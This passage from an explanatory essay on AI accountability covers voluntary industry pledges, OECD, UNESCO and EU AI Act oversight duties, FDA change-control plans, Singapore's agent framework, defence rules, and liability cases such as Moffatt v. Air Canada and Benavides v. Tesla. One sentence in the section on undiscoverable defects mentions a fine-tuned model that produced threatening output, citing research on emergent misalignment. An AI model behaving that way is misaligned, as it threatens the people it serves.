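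Ranking Digital Rights is a weaker outside forum, because it works from published policies and can't order a company to open its files. In 2026 it gave Deutsche Telekom 40 points out of 100, which placed the company fourth among the telephone companies it ranked. It credited Deutsche Telekom with extending its human rights commitments to AI and publishing a seven-step complaints procedure. It also found that the company had not shown clear oversight of digital rights risks by its supervisory board, which oversees management, and had disclosed no meaningful engagement with independent groups on these issues. Bovens counts public embarrassment as a consequence, so a poor score counts as one.

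The same assessment also shows what a stronger forum can do. Since 2020, Ranking Digital Rights had criticised StreamOn, a Deutsche Telekom offer that didn't count the use of certain services against a customer's data allowance, because the group thought it contradicted the company's commitment to an open internet. The company ended the offer after a ruling by the EU's highest court and action by Germany's network regulator. StreamOn did not involve AI, but the company had publicly committed itself to a principle there too, and it took a court and a regulator to settle what that principle required.

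On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company and assess its systems. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could ask questions that Ranking Digital Rights can't, because they would see more than published policies.

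Whether the evaluators form a forum in Bovens's sense depends on the terms they work under. If they can publish a critical finding without the company's permission, the company faces at least embarrassment. If they report only to the managers whose work they are assessing, they are closer to consultants. If they could delay a release, the company would face a much stronger consequence. The pledges were less than a month old in early October, so they are better evidence of what the two companies are willing to accept than of what the companies do.

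Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. These measures would address several criticisms of Deutsche Telekom's arrangements, because an outsider could examine the company and its directors would have a specific job. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

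A company that signs the accord and then dismisses a critical auditor would break its commitment but not the law. It might lose the trust of customers or investors, but only if they find out, so it matters a great deal whether the auditors' reports are public. An overseer who can read those reports could question the companies and judge their answers, but without the power to penalise a company that ignores him, he would have to rely on publicity, as Ranking Digital Rights does.

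## How governments and public bodies have interpreted the principle

The White House accord leaves American companies to police themselves. Other public bodies have written their own versions of the principle, first as recommendations to many countries and later as law, guidance for regulated products and military policy. Most say who is responsible, tell people to keep control, or do both. They seldom claim that people already control AI, and they disagree about how much control is enough.

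### Recommendations to many countries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these principles, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. The principles also make the organisations behind AI accountable for its proper functioning, according to their roles. In a passage quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the OECD qualifies the duty to keep control by asking for safeguards "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". If nobody yet knows how to oversee a certain kind of system well, its maker can argue that poor oversight meets this standard.

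UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, puts more weight on assigning responsibility. Under the recommendation its member states adopted in November 2021, governments should ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to people or existing legal entities. The word "existing" excludes making the system itself a legal person in order to hold it responsible. UNESCO also calls for human oversight, by the public as well as by individuals. Only people may decide to hand over control, and only in limited contexts. As a rule, they shouldn't leave life-and-death decisions to a machine.

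Legislators can decide by statute who is legally responsible, but not who deserves blame. UNESCO says it should always be possible to attribute ethical responsibility to someone. That is achievable only if ethical responsibility includes answerability in Kiener's sense, because a person can be answerable without being at fault.

In April 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission listed "human agency and oversight", a duty to keep control, first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Besides people in the loop and on the loop, the group described a *human in command*, who watches the system's wider effects and can decide not to use it. The group accepted that people often can't, and sometimes shouldn't, intervene in every decision. It wanted more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight.

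None of these three texts is binding, so the nurse could not take the bank to court for ignoring them.

### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these ideas into law. It defines an AI system as a system that operates with some autonomy, infers from its input how to produce outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An explanatory passage in the Act describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a model with frozen parameters can also be an AI system.

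The Act's oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness among the high-risk systems, except those used to detect fraud. The list therefore covers models like the bank's.

The Act gives most of the duties to the provider and the deployer. The provider is the software company that sells the adapted loan model under its own name, and the deployer is the bank. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both. The company that trained the underlying model must agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs. The loan officer has no duties under these rules, so a regulator can't fine her for the bank's failures, although the bank can still blame her.

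### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
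- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, tell the deployer which measures to take, or do both. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it seems disproportionate, although a false match can do serious harm in these areas.

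The Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

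Under these rules, the supplier that rents the sealed model to the credit union would have to provide a way to stop it. If the credit union found that the model was discriminating illegally, it couldn't wait for the contract to run out.

The bank's loan officer needed five things to be in control. The Act covers some of them much better than others.

| What she needs | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
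|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Make the system's limits and output understandable | Choose competent people and train them |
| Authority | None | Give her the power to overrule the model |
| A working means of intervention | Provide an override and a way to stop | Use the system as instructed, and suspend it if it is dangerous |
| Time | No specific duty | Perhaps part of "necessary support" |
| A reason to use it | None | None |

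An employer could therefore train the loan officer well and give her full authority, yet still send her 200 refusals a day and pay her by the number she closes. A regulator might say that she lacked the necessary support, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The duty on automation bias is weak too. Providers only have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, and warnings made little difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

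Banks also get special treatment, because complying with the governance rules in financial services law automatically fulfils their main duty to monitor their AI. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the quality of monitoring then depends on rules that may not have been written for self-learning models.

Article 86 gives someone in the nurse's position the right to have the bank clearly explain the system's role in the decision. This is a form of answerability. The explanation might help her challenge the refusal, but it doesn't entitle her to the loan.

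### Rules for systems that keep learning

A model that learns from the results of its own decisions can repeat its mistakes indefinitely. If a high-risk system continues to learn, the Commission's text of *Article 15* requires its developers to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible, and to deal with any that remain.

Suppose the bank's model refuses 300 contract workers a year, 240 of whom would have repaid. Because they never get loans, the nightly refit has no repayment data from them that could correct the model. The bank could collect some by lending to 15 of the 300, chosen at random. If the model gives each of them a 50% chance of repaying, the bank should expect seven or eight repayments. Twelve or more would repay less than 2% of the time if the model were right, so 12 repayments would be good evidence that it is wrong. The test would then cost the bank at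 most €18,000, if the other three borrowers each defaulted on €6,000.

The rule covers systems that continue to learn after release. It is less clear whether it applies to a bank that freezes its model and has engineers retrain it every January on the bank's own loans, although this creates the same feedback loop more slowly.

A provider must complete an assessment before selling a high-risk system, and a *substantial modification* normally requires a new one. A model that keeps learning and refits itself every night might therefore need 365 assessments a year. Under the Commission's text of *Article 43*, however, changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

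The Commission's *Recital 128* describes the learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This wording doesn't mention parameters, so it seems broad enough to cover an agent with frozen weights that changes its behaviour by saving notes.

No provider can determine a model's future weights, so the exception must refer to something less exact. For the loan model, the software company might document that the model refits nightly on the last five years of repayments, that it must wrongly refuse no more than 6% of creditworthy contract workers, and that the company will restore the previous version if the model exceeds this limit. A description such as "The model will improve with experience" would determine nothing. The rule doesn't specify how precise the description must be, and a very loose one would allow almost any change.

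For credit models, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, without an independent body. The software company therefore sets the limits on its model's learning and decides whether they are good enough, though the authorities can investigate later. The Commission's online copy of Article 43 does not yet include all the changes made by the 2026 amendment, so providers should check the final wording. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the exception fits with the EU's separate law on medical devices.

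### When the European rules will apply

The duties in Articles 14, 15 and 26 do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU signed the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, days before the original deadline of 2 August. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit, hiring and policing. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Lift software that only shortens waits, like Matthias's, may not be covered even then, because it probably isn't a safety component of the lift.

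Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could plausibly claim this exemption for years for a self-learning model. Suppose the bank launches its model in November 2027 and lets it refit every night. The refits will soon change its weights completely but not its design, which includes the nightly refitting. Another recital equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which the Act defines by comparison with an initial assessment, and the bank's model would never have had one.

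The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Providers that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, and the European standards bodies have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. Such guidance may help a company decide how many people it needs for oversight, but courts will ultimately decide what "effectively" means.

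### Planning what a medical device may learn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses *predetermined change control plans* to regulate medical devices with AI. It issued guidance on these plans in December 2024 and again in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the maker can then make the authorised changes without a new application for each.

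A hypothetical device checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its maker wants to retrain it every six months on photographs from the clinics that use it. Under the maker's plan, retraining may change the model's parameters and extend the device to two named cameras, but the device must still check only for diabetic eye disease, and only in adults.

For the method, the maker sets aside photographs of 1,000 diseased eyes and 1,000 healthy ones, which the training team never sees. The maker will release an update only if the updated device finds at least 90% of the diseased eyes and correctly clears at least 88% of the healthy ones. The share of diseased eyes it finds in each age group must also be no more than two percentage points below the share found by the version the FDA first authorised. The impact assessment explains how a new camera might hide early signs of disease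 and how the tests would reveal this.

| Update | Diseased eyes found | Healthy eyes cleared | Largest fall in an age group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 92% | 89% | 1 point | The maker releases it |
| July | 95% | 85% | None | The maker keeps the January version |
| Following January | 93% | 90%, and it now detects glaucoma | None | The maker needs a new application |

If 10,000 people use the device and 1,000 have the disease, the July update would find 30 more people with the disease than the January version. It would also send 360 more healthy people to a specialist. Some doctors would gladly accept that trade-off, but the maker can't release the update just because it now prefers the result. The maker had already settled the trade-off in the plan, where the FDA could question it.

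People decided what retraining could change, what counted as good enough, and what to do if an update failed, although nobody chose the device's new parameters in any of the three updates. The plan therefore makes learned change a design decision that the maker has to justify to an outside body before patients are exposed to it.

A badly written plan can still hide a decline. If the maker compared each update with the previous version instead of the original, the device could get two points worse for older patients each time and still pass, leaving it ten points worse for them after five updates. The test also needs enough patients. If the device finds about 90% of disease and only 100 of the diseased eyes belong to people over 75, the margin of error for that group is about six points either way, so the test could easily miss a two-point fall.

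Plans like this suit devices whose makers can test each version before release. A device that changed after every patient would need automatic tests and a way to return to an earlier version automatically. The American and European approaches have much in common, but the FDA itself reviews the limits a device maker sets, whereas the company selling the loan model would approve its own limits.

### Singapore's framework for agents

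AI agents are harder to plan for because they choose their own steps. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance on them in January 2026 and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It also accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes "impractical at scale".

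IMDA recommends that people approve certain actions by AI agents, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible steps such as payments and deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. If the overseer can't be reached, the agent should not act. People also shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves, so that a junior employee can't use one to get around their own limits.

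The Chinese technology company Tencent applies this approach to its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a command on the computer can be permanent for a project, but the agent has to ask again if a later command looks suspicious. Permanent approval is convenient, but it means the user approves later commands without seeing them.

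The framework also divides responsibility inside an organisation. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams design and test them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. The Singapore office of the accounting firm PwC divides responsibility in a similar way for a system that drafts sections of reports. Employees check each draft, but the team that built the system is responsible for handling changes to the underlying model. This is sensible, since an employee reading a draft can't know that the model has changed.

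IMDA goes further than the AI Act by recommending that organisations track how often overseers override the agent and how long they take, because a very low override rate may mean that they approve everything. However, the rate is hard to interpret by itself. An overseer who rejects 20 of 1,000 requests has done a perfect job if those were the only wrong ones, but she has missed at least 180 if 200 were wrong. The organisation could find out which by slipping in some requests it knows are wrong, as suggested for the bank's loan officer.

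The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. A company that ignores IMDA's advice breaks no rule in the framework, but its conduct may be harder to defend after an accident.

### Control and judgment in defence

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Defence ministries have therefore written their own rules.

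Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a principle of human responsibility in 2022. *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, a training guide produced with the ministry's research laboratory, quotes and explains it. Under the principle, people must clearly establish who is responsible for an AI system and how they will exercise control throughout its life, including when they use it in a new setting. The guide acknowledges that systems which learn after deployment may complicate this, but it still describes people as the only moral agents involved and says they are responsible.

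The British rule also requires clear lines of accountability before anyone uses a system. The designated "duty holder" shouldn't accept responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". This protects well against Elish's moral crumple zone because a person without enough control has a reason to refuse the job, although it works less well if refusing would end an officer's career.

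The United States words the principle differently. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every target. In a 2018 paper for international talks on these weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations. People can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon.

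A commander might study an empty stretch of sea, then activate a system for 20 minutes to intercept incoming missiles, without being able to stop individual shots. She has exercised judgment but has little control. That may be right for missile defence, where waiting for her approval could sink the ship. But the directive's wording could also permit little control in a crowded city, where civilians may arrive after she has decided. The directive deals with part of this problem by requiring weapons to operate within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and to end the engagement or request further instructions if they can't.

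Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, adds that a weapon must be retested if machine learning changes how it operates. This is stricter than the FDA's approach, which requires no further approval for changes that follow the plan.

### A competent overseer who can't keep up

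Suppose a lender offers instant credit to online shoppers, using a model that decides 3,000 applications an hour. The lender appoints an experienced overseer, trains her well, and gives her full authority to reverse decisions and stop the model. She needs five minutes to check an application, so she can check 12 an hour, or one in every 250 the model decides.

One morning, after a nightly refit, the model starts wrongly refusing an extra 10% of applicants, or 300 an hour. If the overseer checks applications at random, she will read ten on average to find the first mistake. That takes 50 minutes, by which time the model has wrongly refused about 250 people.

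An alarm would work much faster. Suppose the model normally refuses 20% of applicants, which is 50 of the 250 it handles in five minutes, and the fault raises this to about 75. The number of refusals normally varies by only about six either way, so an alarm could pause the model within five or ten minutes, after 25 to 50 wrong refusals. Whoever designed the alarm has more control over the damage than the overseer does. The overseer's useful work begins after the pause, when she must find out what went wrong and decide whether to restart the model.

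The texts differ on whether appointing her is enough. The military rules don't apply to lenders, so the table applies them by analogy.

| Text | Is a competent overseer enough? |
|---|---|
| OECD principles | Perhaps, if this counts as appropriate to the context |
| UNESCO recommendation | Enough or not, the lender stays responsible, because people chose to give up control |
| EU expert group | Only with more testing and stricter governance |
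| AI Act | No, because people must also be able to oversee the system effectively |
| Singapore's framework | Only if serious or irreversible actions wait for approval |
| UK defence principle | No, if she can't exercise control that matches the risk |
| US directive | Perhaps, if people used appropriate judgment before starting the system |

The AI Act is the hardest to apply. The lender has done what Article 26 requires in choosing its overseer, but that doesn't mean people can oversee the system. If the provider sold the system to make 3,000 decisions an hour, with no alarm or other way to supervise it at that speed, the provider has probably breached Article 14. If the provider's instructions required an alarm and the lender never switched it on, the lender is at fault for ignoring them.

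Baum and colleagues think oversight through limits set in advance is arguably compatible with Article 14. The article allows measures built into the system and requires them to suit the system's autonomy and context. But the overseer must also be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and she can't override a refusal she never sees. The articles don't apply yet, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

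A reasonable test is whether the person who reviews a decision can still undo it. The overseer can reverse a wrong refusal the same afternoon, and the shopper loses little if the lender tells him how to ask for a review. Limits, an alarm and a quick review may then be effective oversight. If the same system could also empty a customer's bank account to recover a debt, a review that afternoon might come after his rent payment had failed. The lender would have to make those actions wait for a person's approval, even if this made the system much slower.

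Under the British principle, the overseer could act before any of this happens by refusing the role until the lender installed the alarm and showed her that it worked. Few employees could do that, so the person who accepts responsibility should be senior enough to delay the launch.

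## Legal liability for behaviour that was learned

If the launch goes ahead and the system injures someone, she will usually have to claim compensation, and there are two main routes. In a *negligence* claim, she must show that a person's or company's failure to take reasonable care caused her injury. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that in a *strict product liability* claim, she must show that a defect in a product caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Courts developed both routes for products that behaved as their makers had built them to, and neither is well suited to learned behaviour.

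### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose the family of the child hurt by Matthias's galloping robot dog sues the maker for negligence. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury without it, and L the size of the loss. If a speed limiter costs $2 per dog, one dog in 10,000 would otherwise injure a child, and each injury costs $50,000, then P × L is $5. That is more than the $2 cost, so the maker should have fitted the limiter.

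But the maker needs a rough estimate of P to do this sum. If nobody has ever seen a robot change its gait, an honest engineer might put P at almost zero. Negligence therefore depends on foreseeability, and on how broadly a court describes the type of harm the maker should have foreseen. The family also has to show what a careful company would have tested, although the maker holds most of the records.

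Strict liability removes the argument about what the engineers should have foreseen, but the family still has to identify a defect. American courts distinguish a *manufacturing defect*, where one item departs from its intended design, from a *design defect*, which affects the whole product line. Suppose two robot dogs are identical when they leave the factory, but one learns to gallop in a house with a long corridor while the other lives in a small flat and never does. The galloping dog doesn't have a manufacturing defect, because the maker intended every dog to learn from its surroundings. The family has to argue that the design was defective, perhaps because a dog rewarded for saving power needed a limit on its speed. In many American states they must also show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which brings back much of the argument about whether the engineers took enough care.

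Timing is another difficulty, because this dog learned to gallop after it left the maker, and courts traditionally assess product liability by the product's condition when it left.

### An airline blames its chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused him the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. According to a BBC report quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

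British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him C$812.02 in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, finding that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of what it told customers.

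*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and no higher court appears to have reviewed it. It was also an easy case, because Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own published policy. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a company is liable for an error it could not have found even with care. But the decision does show that a company gains little by claiming that its software is responsible for its own actions.

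### What California removed and what it left

California has since ruled out a similar excuse by statute. AB 316, which became Civil Code section 1714.46 on 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

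If the robot dog injures a child in California, the maker can make some arguments and not others.

| The maker's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The dog taught itself to gallop, so the dog caused the injury and we did not | Barred |
| The child tripped over a rug before the dog reached him | Allowed, because it concerns causation |
| No one had ever seen a robot develop a new gait, and no known test would have revealed it | Allowed, because it concerns foreseeability |
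| The parents switched off the indoor speed limit | Allowed, because it concerns someone else's fault |

The barred argument and the argument about foreseeability rely on nearly the same facts, so a jury may still hear that the dog taught itself to gallop. But the maker's lawyer has to connect this to what the company could have known, and the family can then ask what the company tested and why it set no speed limit. This is an improvement because it shifts the dispute towards people's design decisions.

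Courts could still struggle to decide when a defendant may argue that an AI acted unforeseeably. According to one of the California Legislature's analyses of AB 316, the bill was meant to bar that argument, yet the enacted text expressly permits evidence about foreseeability. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might read the bill as banning any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

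AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before. The family still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other legal wrong, and a negligence claim can still fail if nobody could have foreseen this type of harm, so part of Matthias's gap remains. The Rules Committee's analysis presents the bill as preserving the principle that "humans are responsible for the harms they cause", but the bill only stops defendants from blaming the machine.

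The section may have little practical effect. The Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the forbidden defence, and according to the Legislature's analysis, companies sued over AI had relied on other arguments, such as free speech. No court appears to have published a decision applying the section yet.

### A jury divides the fault

Tesla blamed the driver, a defence that AB 316 would allow. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached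 down for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at that speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake.

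Tesla also had records of how McGee used Autopilot. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot back on. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was for highways and other limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane roads like this one.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims about design and warnings go to a jury. She held that McGee's admission of unsafe driving didn't automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

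In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the victims and wasn't a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, which implies total losses of nearly $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

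The main arguments about design concerned the human decisions to let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and to rely on a weak system for keeping them attentive. It would have been harder to prove that the trained parts of the car should have acted differently. The plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, never conclusively said that the emergency brakes should have triggered. *Benavides v. Tesla* therefore supports Bryson's advice to examine what developers did, but it is weaker evidence of how a jury would treat behaviour the car had learned.

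The verdict isn't final. Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, as Insurance Journal reported, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court of appeals. In November, Tesla was still urging that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal.

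### Europe makes software a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with learned behaviour much more directly. It replaces the 1985 product liability directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The text originally said "after 9 December", as many summaries do, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. The original wording would have left products marketed on 9 December under neither directive, because Article 21 keeps the old rules for products marketed before that date.

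Software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds that software into its own commercial product can still be liable for it.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. In an explanatory passage, the European Union adds that a manufacturer which designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is close to a direct reply to Matthias, since the maker chose to sell a dog that could behave unexpectedly and isn't excused when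 it does. However, the operative article makes learning only one factor among many, and the family must still prove that the dog was defective.

Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, and manufacturers have to expect some misuse, including lapses of concentration. The directive also treats shared fault differently from the Florida jury. Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable even if a third party contributed to the harm. If a European court found a car defective after a crash like the one in Key Largo, the manufacturer would owe the bystanders full compensation rather than a third, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. However, the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and a court could reduce compensation for an injured person who was at fault.

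Contracts can't limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. This removes much of what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, but only for certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or financial loss alone, so the nurse whose loan the bank refused gets nothing under it. Neither does a customer whose AI agent wastes his money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves such losses to its clients.

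### When the dog changes after the sale

Suppose a European family buys a robot dog in March 2027, and it learns to gallop in June 2033. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. Article 11 removes this defence if software within the manufacturer's control caused the defect. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. If the dog still connects to the manufacturer's servers in 2033, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the dog walked normally in 2027.

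If the maker gave up that ability in 2030, it might try the defence again. The family could answer that the dog was defective from the start, because the maker sold it with learning that had no speed limit. That seems the better argument, since the dog needed no new software to become dangerous.

Learning can also amount to a *substantial modification*, which makes the dog legally a new product from the moment it changes. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

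- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

This matters because the right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, unless the injured person has already started a claim. For the dog, that would be in March 2037. If learning to gallop was a substantial modification, the ten years start again in June 2033, and a child injured in 2038 could still claim. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification after the start date can bring an older product under the new rules, so learning might also have this effect.

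The first condition gives a maker an incentive to write "the dog may learn new gaits" in its risk assessment, because doing so may prevent the ten-year period from starting again. But the family's lawyer could use the same sentence to show that the maker knew about the danger and did nothing. The maker is safest if it writes the sentence and also fits the speed limiter.

### Help with proof

The family still has to prove the damage, the defect and the connection between them. If their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume some facts in the family's favour.

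| What the family shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The dog was defective |
| The dog broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of injury | The dog was defective |
| The dog obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The dog was defective |
| The dog was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
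| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last row matters most for self-learning systems. The EU gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain an AI system's inner workings. Suppose a court normally has to be 90% sure of a defect, and the family's expert, who can't interpret the dog's weights, is only 60% sure. The family would normally lose, but with the presumption they could win unless the maker showed that the dog wasn't defective. The directive gives no percentages, so judges will have to decide what "likely" means.

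### What nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company's own engineers knew. This standard applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so the maker of a connected robot dog can't ignore research published after the sale.

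A company whose fine-tuned model began producing threatening output could plausibly have used this defence before Betley's team reported emergent misalignment in 2025. The defence isn't available to a company that releases such a model under the new rules, even if none of its engineers has read the research.

The defence is in tension with the statement that makers remain liable for unexpected behaviour. Much depends on whether the court treats the defect as the galloping, which perhaps no one could have discovered beforehand, or as the lack of any limit on what the dog could learn to do, which an engineer could have found by reading the design. The second description seems fairer when an ordinary safeguard would have prevented the injury. But if no safeguard known at the time would have helped, the defence probably succeeds, and the family gets no compensation under the directive.

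Countries can close this remaining gap. Those that already deny manufacturers the defence may keep doing so, and others may remove it for specific types of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as the supplier of the dog's learning software. This should help where many parties built a product, although suppliers can still refuse to disclose trade secrets.

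Other countries were late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. Austria had consulted on a draft, but its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The delay matters because people normally can't bring a claim against a private company directly under a directive until their own country has adopted it.

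Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products. Its Law Commission proposed this in October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### The liability law that Europe dropped

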